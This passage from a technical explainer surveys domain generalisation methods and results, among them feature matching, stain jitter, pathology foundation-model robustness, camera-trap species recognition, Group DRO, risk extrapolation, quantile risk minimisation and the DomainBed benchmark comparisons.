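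Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect it. It uses a similarity function $k$, typically $k(z,u) = \exp(-\lVert z-u\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. With $z, \tilde z$ drawn from one hospital and $u, \tilde u$ from the other, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(z,\tilde z)] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,\tilde u)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)]$$

The penalty is positive if patches are on average more similar within a hospital than between hospitals. With this choice of $k$, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

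Domain-adversarial training, known as DANN, replaces the fixed formula with a second network, the discriminator $D$, which learns to predict the hospital from the features. If $L$ is the discriminator's loss, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{D}\;\; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \;-\; \lambda\, L(D\circ\Phi)$$

The discriminator is trained to minimise $L$, while the feature network is trained to maximise it without losing accuracy on the tumour labels. Training has succeeded when the discriminator does no better than guessing. The class-conditional version also gives the discriminator the label, or the model's prediction of it. This matches the feature distributions separately for tumour and healthy patches, instead of matching the overall distributions.

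### When tumour rates differ

Matching the overall distribution of features across hospitals does harm when the hospitals differ in how common tumours are. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patches, and 500 of A's patches and 100 of B's contain tumour. Because a model's predictions depend only on its features, if those features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the model must label the same number of patches "tumour" at each.

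| Patches labelled "tumour" at each hospital | Fewest errors at A | Fewest errors at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 300 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

No choice brings the total below 400 errors. In general, the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the tumour rates, here 40 percentage points. A model with a feature that identified tumours perfectly would make no errors at either hospital, but the feature's distribution would differ between A and B, so the penalty pushes the network to distort it.

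*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for approximate matching. If label rates differ enough, reducing both the mismatch and the error at the old site can only raise the error at the new one. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that matching methods are fundamentally flawed when label rates differ. According to the survey of domain adaptation, Zhao and colleagues also saw the effect in practice when they trained matching methods on collections of handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly and later fell, while accuracy on the old one kept improving. The fall was clearer when label rates differed more. Without labels from the new site, a developer cannot tell when to stop training.

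Class-conditional matching avoids the problem in the example, because B's 100 tumour patches only have to resemble A's 500. But it needs labels, and at a new site without them it has to rely on the model's own predictions, which may be wrong.

Equal label rates do not make overall matching safe either. Zhao and colleagues point out that the features can match perfectly while the error rates at the two sites still add up to 100%. This happens if B's tumour patches get the features of A's healthy patches, and B's healthy patches get those of A's tumour patches. Labels rule out this swap between training hospitals, but not at a new one.

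### Results on Camelyon17

Two studies ran matching methods on Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues averaged their results over 10 runs, and Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) averaged theirs over 20 in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. The last two methods in the table alter the training images instead.

| Method | Fifth hospital, Koh and colleagues | Fifth hospital, Gao and colleagues | Familiar hospitals, Gao and colleagues |
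|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 70.3% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 62.3% | 92.3% |
| DANN | not tested | 64.5% | 86.1% |
| IRM | 64.2% | 62.4% | 88.0% |
| RandAugment (generic changes) | not tested | 75.3% | 94.9% |
| Stain jitter | not tested | 90.5% | 96.7% |

CORAL did clearly worse than pooled training in the first study. In the second, the differences between pooled training, CORAL, DANN and IRM are within the margin of error, so matching at best made no difference. (The section on DomainBed compares these methods over many data sets.) Even a developer who validated on a separate hospital would have wrongly chosen CORAL over pooled training. CORAL was slightly more accurate at the fourth hospital, which Koh and colleagues used for validation (86.2% against 84.9%), but 11 points less accurate at the fifth.

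Differing tumour rates cannot explain this, because half the patches are tumours at every hospital, which is also why Gao and colleagues ran plain DANN here and not the class-conditional version. They attribute the result to differences between the hospitals' patients. At two of the training hospitals most patients have an earlier stage of cancer, while at the third nearly half have a later stage, and the stage affects how the tumour cells look. A network that has to make features from the three hospitals indistinguishable must discard some of this useful information along with the colour. Class-conditional matching would probably have the same drawback, since the tumour patches themselves differ between hospitals. Matching features across three hospitals may also do little to help at a fifth with unusual slides, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

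### Stain jitter

Stain jitter starts from knowledge of how the hospitals differ. During training, a program changes the colour of each patch at random, in ways that a different laboratory might have produced, and leaves the label as it was. Gao and colleagues used a procedure by Tellez and colleagues:

1. Take the negative logarithm of the pixel values, which gives the amount of light the tissue absorbed.
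2. Multiply by a fixed matrix that converts absorbed light into amounts of haematoxylin, eosin and a third stain.
3. Multiply these amounts by a random factor between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$, and add a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.
4. Convert the result back into colours.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a stain amount of 0.8 ends up somewhere between 0.62 and 0.98. The shapes of the cells do not change.

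Stain jitter brought accuracy at the fifth hospital to 90.5%, 25 points above pooled training. It also made accuracy much more consistent between runs. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, against 12 for pooled training. The gain in accuracy required no new labels and is about twice what Koh and colleagues got from an extra slide, though the two studies started from different baselines. With CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, accuracy started much higher, and stain jitter raised it from 96.0% to 97.1%.

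This is unfair as a comparison of algorithms, because CORAL and DANN had to learn the role of colour from three hospitals' data. Koh and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for methods that use colour-specific techniques. But a hospital that only wants a working model has no reason to avoid those techniques.

### Which differences to vary

Gao and colleagues derived a general rule from the success of stain jitter. They sort features by whether each one varies between sites and whether it helps to predict the label at sites in general. The tissue examples below are partly based on theirs.

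| | Helps to predict the label | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between sites | signs of cancer stage | stain colour |
| Same at all sites | signs common to all tumours | orientation of the patch |

Generic augmentations, such as flipping the image, mostly vary the features in the bottom-right cell. Methods that aim for complete invariance remove all the features in the top row. A targeted augmentation varies only the features in the top-right cell, which differ between sites and are irrelevant to the label.

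Stain colour is irrelevant across hospitals in general, but at the three training hospitals it happens to separate tumour from healthy patches fairly well. Adding hospitals would correct this coincidence, but adding patches from the same three would not. Gao and colleagues calculated how many hospitals it takes in a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ training sites. The sites are a random sample of all sites, so the result describes the average case, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues studied the worst case for IRM. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary between sites, and $K$ the extra error of a model that ignores all of them, compared with the best possible model.

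- Pooled training has an expected extra error of at least $K(1 - D/p)$ when $D < p$. Generic augmentation does not change this.
- Complete invariance always has an extra error of exactly $K$, however many sites there are.
- With targeted augmentation, once there are enough sites, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$. The number of sites needed depends on the useful features alone.

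Suppose that 5 useful and 500 spurious features vary between sites, and that the variance between sites is 10 times the variance within a site. With 200 training sites, the theorems imply that the extra error is at least 60% of $K$ for pooled training and at most about 6% of $K$ for targeted augmentation. They give no guarantee for targeted augmentation with three training sites, as in Camelyon17, so the evidence there comes from the experiment.

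A test on bird recordings supports the advice to keep the useful features. Models had to recognise species at new microphones and were scored by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Pooled training scored 27.8. Pasting the calls over background noise from any region raised this to 33.7. Using only noise from the same region, which preserves clues to the habitat, raised it to 37.8. More than half the gain therefore came from varying the background at all, and the rest came from limiting the noise to the same region.

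The method's weakness is that someone has to know what differs between hospitals. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets this information from the new hospital's unlabelled images instead, which makes it domain adaptation. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. The strength of the waves carries much of the colour and contrast, and their alignment carries most of the shapes. The paper's method keeps the alignment from a labelled patch, mixes in wave strengths from another hospital's patch, then blends in some of that patch's pixels. It reached 96.3% accuracy at the fifth hospital. The same training without any mixing reached 91.4%, so most of the advantage over pooled training probably came from pretraining on unlabelled images. Blending pixels alone lowered accuracy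 to 69.8%, perhaps because it lays one tissue over another and blurs the cells.

Wang and colleagues also measured how recognisable a hospital is by training classifiers to tell apart patches that had the same label but came from different hospitals. The classifiers were wrong 1.5% of the time on unaltered patches and still only 2.9% of the time after stain jitter, yet stain jitter had raised accuracy on tumours to 90.5%. A model can therefore transfer fairly well even if it keeps some trace of the hospital, which the matching methods try to remove.

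### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Pathology research now relies heavily on foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of unlabelled slides. The model turns each patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a hospital can train a small classifier on these embeddings with few labels of its own. If the training slides came from enough laboratories, differences in staining might no longer matter.

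de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this hope on ten public models. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch $i$, they found the $k = 50$ patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type $y_i$ and how many shared its centre $c_i$. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

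$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the neighbours of patch $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 30 of the 50 neighbours typically share the cancer type and 25 share the centre, the index is 1.2. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74.

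A high index is a good sign only if the model also recognises cancer types well. Two random patches in this data set have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so embeddings with no information would score about 1.

More worryingly, the hospital's signature was directly involved in these models' errors, although stain jitter had shown that a recognisable hospital need not do much harm. de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For the two cancer types with data from all five centres, 20% of these neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own centre if centres did not matter. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. A simple classifier on the Phikon-v2 embeddings also identified the centre 99.3% of the time, compared with 83% for the cancer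 type.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarises a larger study by Kömen and colleagues, in which 20 foundation models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 for robustness and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Kömen and colleagues also combined two repairs: stain normalisation, which recolours all slides to a common standard, and batch correction, which removes differences between centres from the embeddings. Accuracy still dropped from one centre to another, so a hospital that applies both repairs to a finished model should expect some loss. The repairs resemble the two families of training methods, with stain normalisation working on the images and batch correction on the features.

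Ebbert and Della Corte's test shows that part of such a loss can occur without any change of hospital. They graded tissue in nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same institution, using a simple classifier on top of each of seven foundation models. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the classifier had trained on other patches from the same slide, but 47% to 60% when it had trained only on the other eight slides. Virchow2, the most robust model in de Jong and colleagues' comparison, had the lowest accuracy on the unseen slides, at 47%. HistoEncoder, a smaller model trained only on prostate tissue, had the highest, at 60%, although its embeddings were also the most reliable for identifying the slide, with 90% accuracy.

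Nine slides are too few to rank the models firmly, but the drop appeared in all seven models. On Camelyon17, the 93.2% that Koh and colleagues measured at familiar hospitals came from patches on the training slides, so some of the fall to 70.3% probably reflects new patients rather than the new hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a study in which mixing one patient's patches between training and validation data inflated results by up to 41%. A hospital that checks a foundation model on its own slides should therefore keep all of a patient's patches on the same side of the split.

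## Camera traps: training for the worst location

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place outdoors, where heat or movement triggers it to take a burst of photographs. Software that identifies the animals in the pictures does worse at new cameras than at the ones that supplied its training data, because each location has its own background, light, camera angle and mix of species. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports that projects now deploy dozens or even hundreds of camera traps. That is enough to measure how a model's errors vary between locations, which was not possible with five hospitals. The methods in this section change how much each location counts in training, whereas stain jitter and other targeted augmentations change the training images.

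### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in one region, so that the same species could appear at all of them. They trained the network on images that ten cameras took on even-numbered days, and tested it at familiar locations on images the same cameras took on odd-numbered days. They used nine other cameras to test it at new locations and the last one for validation.

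| What the network received | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal only, cropped by hand | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animals, most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping out most of the background halves the error at new cameras, but it is still more than twice the error at familiar cameras. The background is therefore only part of the problem. A difference in species mix is probably not the main cause either, since the mix was similar across the two groups of cameras. Beery and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training with each camera as an environment, but it did not help.

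A model needs an estimated 10,000 training images of a species to have the same error rate at new cameras as it has at familiar ones with 500 images. The estimate is rough because the curves behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

Finding an animal proved easier than naming it. A network that draws boxes around animals scored about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones, and about 85% at both when it could use the whole burst of images. Current systems therefore handle the two tasks separately. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes solutions for finding animals as broadly transferable and those for naming them as specific to a region.

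### iWildCam: 323 cameras in several countries

The iWildCam task in *WILDS* has 203,029 images and 182 classes, one of which, "empty", covers about a third of the images. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, with 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. Their main score is macro F1, as in the test on bird recordings, because it counts every species equally, including endangered animals, which are rare but often the most important to monitor.

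| Method | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Accuracy, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 72.7% |
| Equal weight for every class | 42.2 | 26.2 | 68.8% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.8% |

At new cameras, pooled training's accuracy fell only 4 points from 75.7%, while its macro F1 fell 16 points. Performance therefore seems to drop most on rare species, yet giving every class equal weight made the results worse. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM did so badly because its penalty is hard to estimate for cameras with few images. The median camera has 194 images, and some have only one.

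CORAL's 1.8-point lead over pooled training has little practical value. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, so a developer could not have relied on validation scores to pick the better method.

Larger networks have helped more. Wizwand's list of published results, *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, includes scores of 41.4 for pooled training with a much larger network and 46.0 for a method for fine-tuning pretrained networks. Both entries date from 2022, and the list has none after 2023. The section on CLIP covers what pretraining contributes.

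### General wildlife models in 2026

Conservation groups can now start from a general model, SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million images with over 2,000 labels. It works with MegaDetector, which finds the animals, and can use the country where an image was taken to rule out species not found there, such as kangaroos in England. When its confidence in a species is low, it may return a broader group, such as the cat family.

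Google permits local tuning but does not generally recommend it. Its instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *SpeciesNet*, say that fine-tuning may help "in some cases", such as when the model handles local species badly. Google offers a tutorial but no official procedure, and lists nine locally trained models that it knew of in June 2026, including ones for Hawaii, central India and Victoria, Australia. Beery, Morris and Yang, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, favour local training more clearly. They propose a general detector followed by a classifier trained on a small set of labelled local images, because accuracy can collapse in a region with unfamiliar species.

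A British test shows the value of local labels. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, fine-tuned DeepFaune, a French model for European wildlife, on 42,719 cropped images of 28 British classes. On 20,212 images from a citizen-science project, the tuned model was right 88.8% of the time, against 56.5% for the latest DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet. But DeepFaune has only one label for all squirrels, while British conservationists have to tell protected red squirrels from invasive grey ones. When Fergus scored both models using DeepFaune's coarser labels, the untuned model got 91.4% and the tuned one 88.8%, a difference that may be due to chance.

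The tuning therefore added new names to the model's labels but did not improve its recognition of animals it could already identify. No domain generalisation method could have supplied those names, because the original labels did not include them. Adding them took little data or computing time. Training on a tenth of the images, about 150 per class, gave similar accuracy and took 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

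*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that ecologists mostly need a model that stays reliable at a fixed site as seasons and animals change. Simple fine-tuning on a site's past images can make the model perform worse on later ones than it would have without tuning. The study's project page reports consistently better results from a training method that corrects for rare species and updates only a small set of added weights.

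### An average that hides a bad location

A survey that keeps adding cameras cannot label images at each one before using it, so it needs a model that rarely fails badly. Suppose a project has five training cameras and a choice of three models, with these invented error rates:

| | Ridge | Meadow | Road | Forest | River | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 44% | 18% | 44% |
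| Model B | 18% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Pooled training selects model A because it has the best average. But if otters live only at the river, a survey that used model A could miss nearly half of them. Model B is 3 points worse on average but almost halves the worst error. Some methods would choose model C, even though it is no better than B at any of the five cameras.

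### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest risk among the training environments:

$$\min_f\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f)$$

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, provide an algorithm that makes this practical for neural networks. Each environment has a weight $q_e$, and the weights add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps:

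1. Raise the weights of environments with high risk, by setting $q_e \leftarrow q_e\,\exp(\eta R^e(f))$ and then dividing all weights by their sum.
2. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the weighted risk, $\sum_e q_e R^e(f)$.

$\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. If the five cameras start with a weight of 20% each and $\eta = 1$, model A's errors raise the river's weight to 26% after one update. If the errors did not change, the river's weight would reach 86% after ten updates. In practice, the network's error at the river falls as the river's weight grows, until the error at another camera is just as high.

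Large networks can fit their training images perfectly. The loss is then close to zero at every training location, including the worst, so giving that location more weight has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO fails in such networks unless training stops early or includes a strong penalty on large network weights. With these measures, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks.

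The guarantee extends to new locations that are mixtures of the old ones, because a model's error on a mixture cannot be higher than its error at the worst training camera. If 60% of a new camera's pictures are like the river's and 40% are like the ridge's, model A's error there is 30% and model B's is 22%. The guarantee does not cover a new location with an unfamiliar background, because that location is not a mixture of the old ones.

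### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), assume that new locations may differ from the training locations in the same ways that the training locations differ from each other, but more strongly. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes Group DRO as interpolating between the training risks and REx as extrapolating beyond them.

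The extension allows negative weights, provided the weights still add up to 1. If the lowest permitted weight is −0.2, the most pessimistic choice gives −0.2 to each of the four easier cameras and 1.8 to the river. Model A's error at this extrapolated location is $1.8 \times 44\% - 0.2 \times 46\% = 70\%$. Model B's is 29%, and model C's is 25%. Model C would therefore be the safest choice for a camera that is like the river but more extreme.

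The practical version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}_e\left(R^e(f)\right)$$

The variance is 0.0171 for model A, 0.0006 for model B and zero for model C. V-REx selects A when $\beta$ is below about 9, B when it is between about 9 and 360, and C above that. Krueger and colleagues prove that the risks must become equal as $\beta$ grows to infinity, since any remaining difference would make the penalty infinite. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the method's theoretical support too weak and proposed a slightly different penalty with stronger support.

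Equal risks across locations are a sensible goal only if the task is about equally hard everywhere. A camera in dark undergrowth takes pictures in which even an expert cannot always identify the animal, and the easiest way to equalise error rates is to make more mistakes at easier locations, such as a meadow.

Eastwood and colleagues show that requiring equal risks across locations can even select the wrong feature. Take a cause $X_1$ of the label and a consequence $X_2$, with $Y = X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = Y + N_2$, where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent noise. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ leaves an error equal to the variance of $N_Y$, while predicting it by $X_2$ leaves the variance of $N_2$. If only the variance of $N_Y$ differs between locations, only $X_2$ gives equal risks, so the consequence is selected. IRM would choose the cause, because it selects for a stable relation to the label rather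 than a stable error. The consequence gives steadier performance as long as its relation to the label doesn't change.

### Quantile risk minimisation

Quantile risk minimisation trains a model to minimise the level that its risk at a new location stays below with a chosen probability $\alpha$. It estimates this level by treating the training locations as a random sample of all locations.

If risks follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this level is $\mu + z_\alpha\sigma$, where $z_\alpha$ is 0 for $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. For the three models it is:

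| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 35% | 48% |
| Model B | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each model is the best choice at one of these levels. Like V-REx, the method penalises spread, but a project manager can choose $\alpha$ by deciding how many bad cameras the survey can tolerate, which isn't possible with V-REx's $\beta$.

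Risks need not follow a normal distribution, so Eastwood and colleagues usually place a small bell curve over each training risk and add the curves up. The result extends beyond the largest training risk, which allows for new locations that are worse than any so far. They prove that the estimated level approaches the true one as the numbers of locations and of images per location grow. Five cameras are far too few to say anything precise about the worst 1% of locations. (The section on robots covers how many environments are enough.)

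The method's weak point is that it needs a random sample of locations. Koh and colleagues' random split of the cameras roughly meets this requirement, but a survey that expands from savannah into rainforest does not. Eastwood and colleagues suggest collecting data to meet it, for example by picking 100 US hospitals at random before training a model for all US hospitals.

### Scores at new cameras

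Eastwood and colleagues measured the loss at each of iWildCam's 48 test cameras. Lower is better.

| Method | Average | Median camera | 90% of cameras are below | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
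| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, a model that gives all 182 classes the same probability scores 5.2. At its worst camera, the pooled model therefore did about as badly as this uniform guess. Group DRO, which trains for the worst location, did worse than pooled training both on average and at the worst new camera.

Quantile risk minimisation with $\alpha = 0.99$ cut the worst loss by a third, which is encouraging, but the worst loss comes from a single camera. With $\alpha = 0.25$ it did badly, with an average loss of 2.03. Surprisingly, settings meant to protect against bad locations had a lower average loss than pooled training, which aims to minimise the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample. The loss function may also explain the result, because it heavily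 penalises confident wrong answers, so a less confident model can score a lower loss without identifying more animals correctly.

Neither iWildCam comparison includes V-REx, but Eastwood and colleagues also report accuracy on four of the Terra Incognita cameras. Each method was trained on three cameras and tested on the fourth.

| Method | Average accuracy over the four | Accuracy at the hardest camera |
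|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 46.1% | 35.7% |
| Group DRO | 43.2% | 36.4% |
| V-REx | 46.4% | 38.7% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 47.8% | 38.8% |

The margins of error at the hardest camera are as large as 4 points, so these figures are too imprecise to show that any of the three methods beats pooled training there. Three training cameras also give V-REx and the quantile method very little information about how risk varies between cameras.

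### When does guarding against the worst training location help?

Coloured MNIST shows most clearly how Group DRO can fail. Colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape does so for 75%. Minimising only the worst training risk therefore still favours colour. In the test environment, where the link between colour and label reverses, Eastwood and colleagues measured 29.0% accuracy for Group DRO and 27.9% for pooled training. V-REx reached 71.6% and quantile risk minimisation 71.4%, because both penalise the difference in colour's accuracy between the training environments. Both methods needed a period of pooled training first; without it they reached only 55.2% and 53.4%.

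With camera traps, the worst training camera may also be bad for reasons that don't apply to new cameras. Some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same label, including empty frames taken after the animal has left. A camera with many of these wrong labels will have a high loss whatever the network learns, so Group DRO keeps raising its weight. If that camera has 194 images, most of the training effort goes to about 0.15% of the data, and the network learns less from the other 242 cameras. This may explain part of Group DRO's low macro F1, though nobody has tested it directly.

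Group DRO works much better when the groups at deployment are the same as those in training. Another task in *WILDS* is to recognise toxic online comments, grouped by the identities they mention, such as a religion or gender. New comments mention the same identities, and Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

For camera traps, this suggests grouping images by conditions that recur at new locations, such as darkness or dense vegetation, rather than by camera. A new camera's pictures would then be closer to a mixture of the training groups, which is the case Group DRO's guarantee covers. The guarantee would still not cover a species or habitat that no training camera had recorded.

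## DomainBed: methods compared under equal conditions

Group DRO, CORAL and IRM have each beaten pooled training in some experiments and lost to it in others. The results disagree partly because the experiments used different networks, amounts of tuning and rules for choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a software package that runs every method under the same conditions. In their tests, no method was clearly better than pooled training. Later work has improved pooled training further, and some researchers doubt that such tests could reveal the benefits of invariance.

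### The design

DomainBed contains seven image data sets. Two are artificial: Coloured MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, in which each environment turns the digits by a different angle. In the other five, the environments are styles of picture (PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), collections of photographs or, in Terra Incognita, four camera-trap locations. These five range from about 10,000 images in PACS to 587,000 in DomainNet. Each method goes through the same procedure:

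1. Hold out one environment for testing. Train on 80% of the images from each of the others and keep the remaining 20% for validation.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy in the held-out environment.
4. Do the same for every other environment in the data set and average the results.
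5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices.

Except on the digit datasets, every method starts from the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and trains with the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

The July 2020 version of the Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz paper compares nine methods and reports 45,900 trained networks. The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2021 compares fourteen methods and reports 58,000 networks.

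### Three rules for selecting a model

IRM and CORAL each describe a whole family of models, one for every penalty weight. Someone has to pick a member of the family without labels from the new site, and any rule for doing so rests on an assumption about that site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call a method incomplete if it comes without a selection rule. They also point out that when a paper leaves the rule out, readers can't tell whether the researchers tuned on the test environment. DomainBed applies three rules:

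| Rule | Which settings it picks | What it assumes about the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | those with the best accuracy on the 20% kept back from the training environments | it resembles the training environments |
| Leave-one-environment-out | those that do best, on average, when each training environment in turn is left out and used as a test | it comes from the same distribution over environments |
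| Oracle selection | those with the best accuracy on labelled data from the test environment | nothing, but it needs labels from there |

Leave-one-environment-out takes a lot of computation because it trains extra networks for every combination of settings. It probably accounts for most of the 45,900 trained networks, since the basic procedure needs only 16,740 (nine methods, 31 environments, 20 settings and three repeats). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle selection to show how much better selection could become, but they do not regard it as a valid test. They limit it to the final state of each of the 20 networks.

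On Coloured MNIST, the model-selection rule matters more than the method. In the 2020 version, training-environment validation gave 52.0% for pooled training and 51.8% for IRM, while oracle selection gave 58.5% and 70.2%. The 52% is an average over three cases, one for each held-out environment. In two of them, the training data include the environment with reversed colours, so colour predicts the label correctly for at most half of the training images, and a network learns shape and can reach 75%. In the third, that environment is held out, and the network relies on colour and gets about 10%. These three results average 53%. IRM can do better in the third case, but using colour raises accuracy on the training environments, so validation on them selects against the settings that would achieve this.

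Leave-one-environment-out did even worse here, with 36.7% for pooled training in the 2021 version. This is probably because there are only two training environments, so each trial network is trained on one and tested on the other. If colour predicts opposite labels in the two, a network that learned colour fails the test, and the rule favours settings under which the network learned nothing. Guessing (50%) in two cases and 10% in the third average out at 36.7%.

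### The results

The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven data sets.

| Method | Training-environment validation, 2020 | Leave-one-out, 2020 | Oracle, 2020 | Training-environment validation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 67.5% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
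| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 66.1% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 64.8% |

The comparison also included Mixup and MLDG. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different environments, with their labels blended in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% a photograph of a dog and 30% a sketch of a horse gets the label "70% dog, 30% horse". MLDG is a form of meta-learning that simulates the move to a new environment during training. It sets one training environment aside, computes the weights $\theta'$ that the network would have after a small training step on the others, and then changes the original weights $\theta$ so that $\theta'$ does well on the environment it set aside. Neither gained more than 0.1 points over pooled training under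 training-environment validation.

Of the five methods that the 2021 version added, only SagNet, which discourages a network from relying on a picture's style, beat pooled training, with 67.2% against 66.6%. V-REx reached 65.6%, and marginal transfer learning, the successor to the 2011 method for blood cells, reached 66.2%. In the 2021 table, CORAL scored 65.0% under leave-one-environment-out selection and pooled training scored 63.2%, which contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conclusion that no method beats pooled training by more than one point under any selection rule. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

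These averages are less stable than they look. MMD fell from 66.8% to 63.3% between versions, mostly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The scores are also close together partly because a method whose penalty weight can go down to almost zero can always be tuned to behave almost like pooled training, and validation on familiar environments will often select a low weight.

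Earlier papers had reported larger gains over pooled training, often because their baseline was weak. In the 2021 version, replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of pooled training by 3.7 points on average, far more than any special method did. The method RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, but in DomainBed it reached 85.2%, while pooled training reached 85.5%.

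Labels from the new environment helped more than any method, even when used only to choose among trained networks. On Terra Incognita, oracle selection raised the accuracy of pooled training from 46.1% to 53.0% in the 2021 version. It used a fifth of the pictures from the new camera, or about 1,200 on average. If a survey team can label a few hundred pictures at a new location, it may therefore be worth using them to pick a model, even without training on them.

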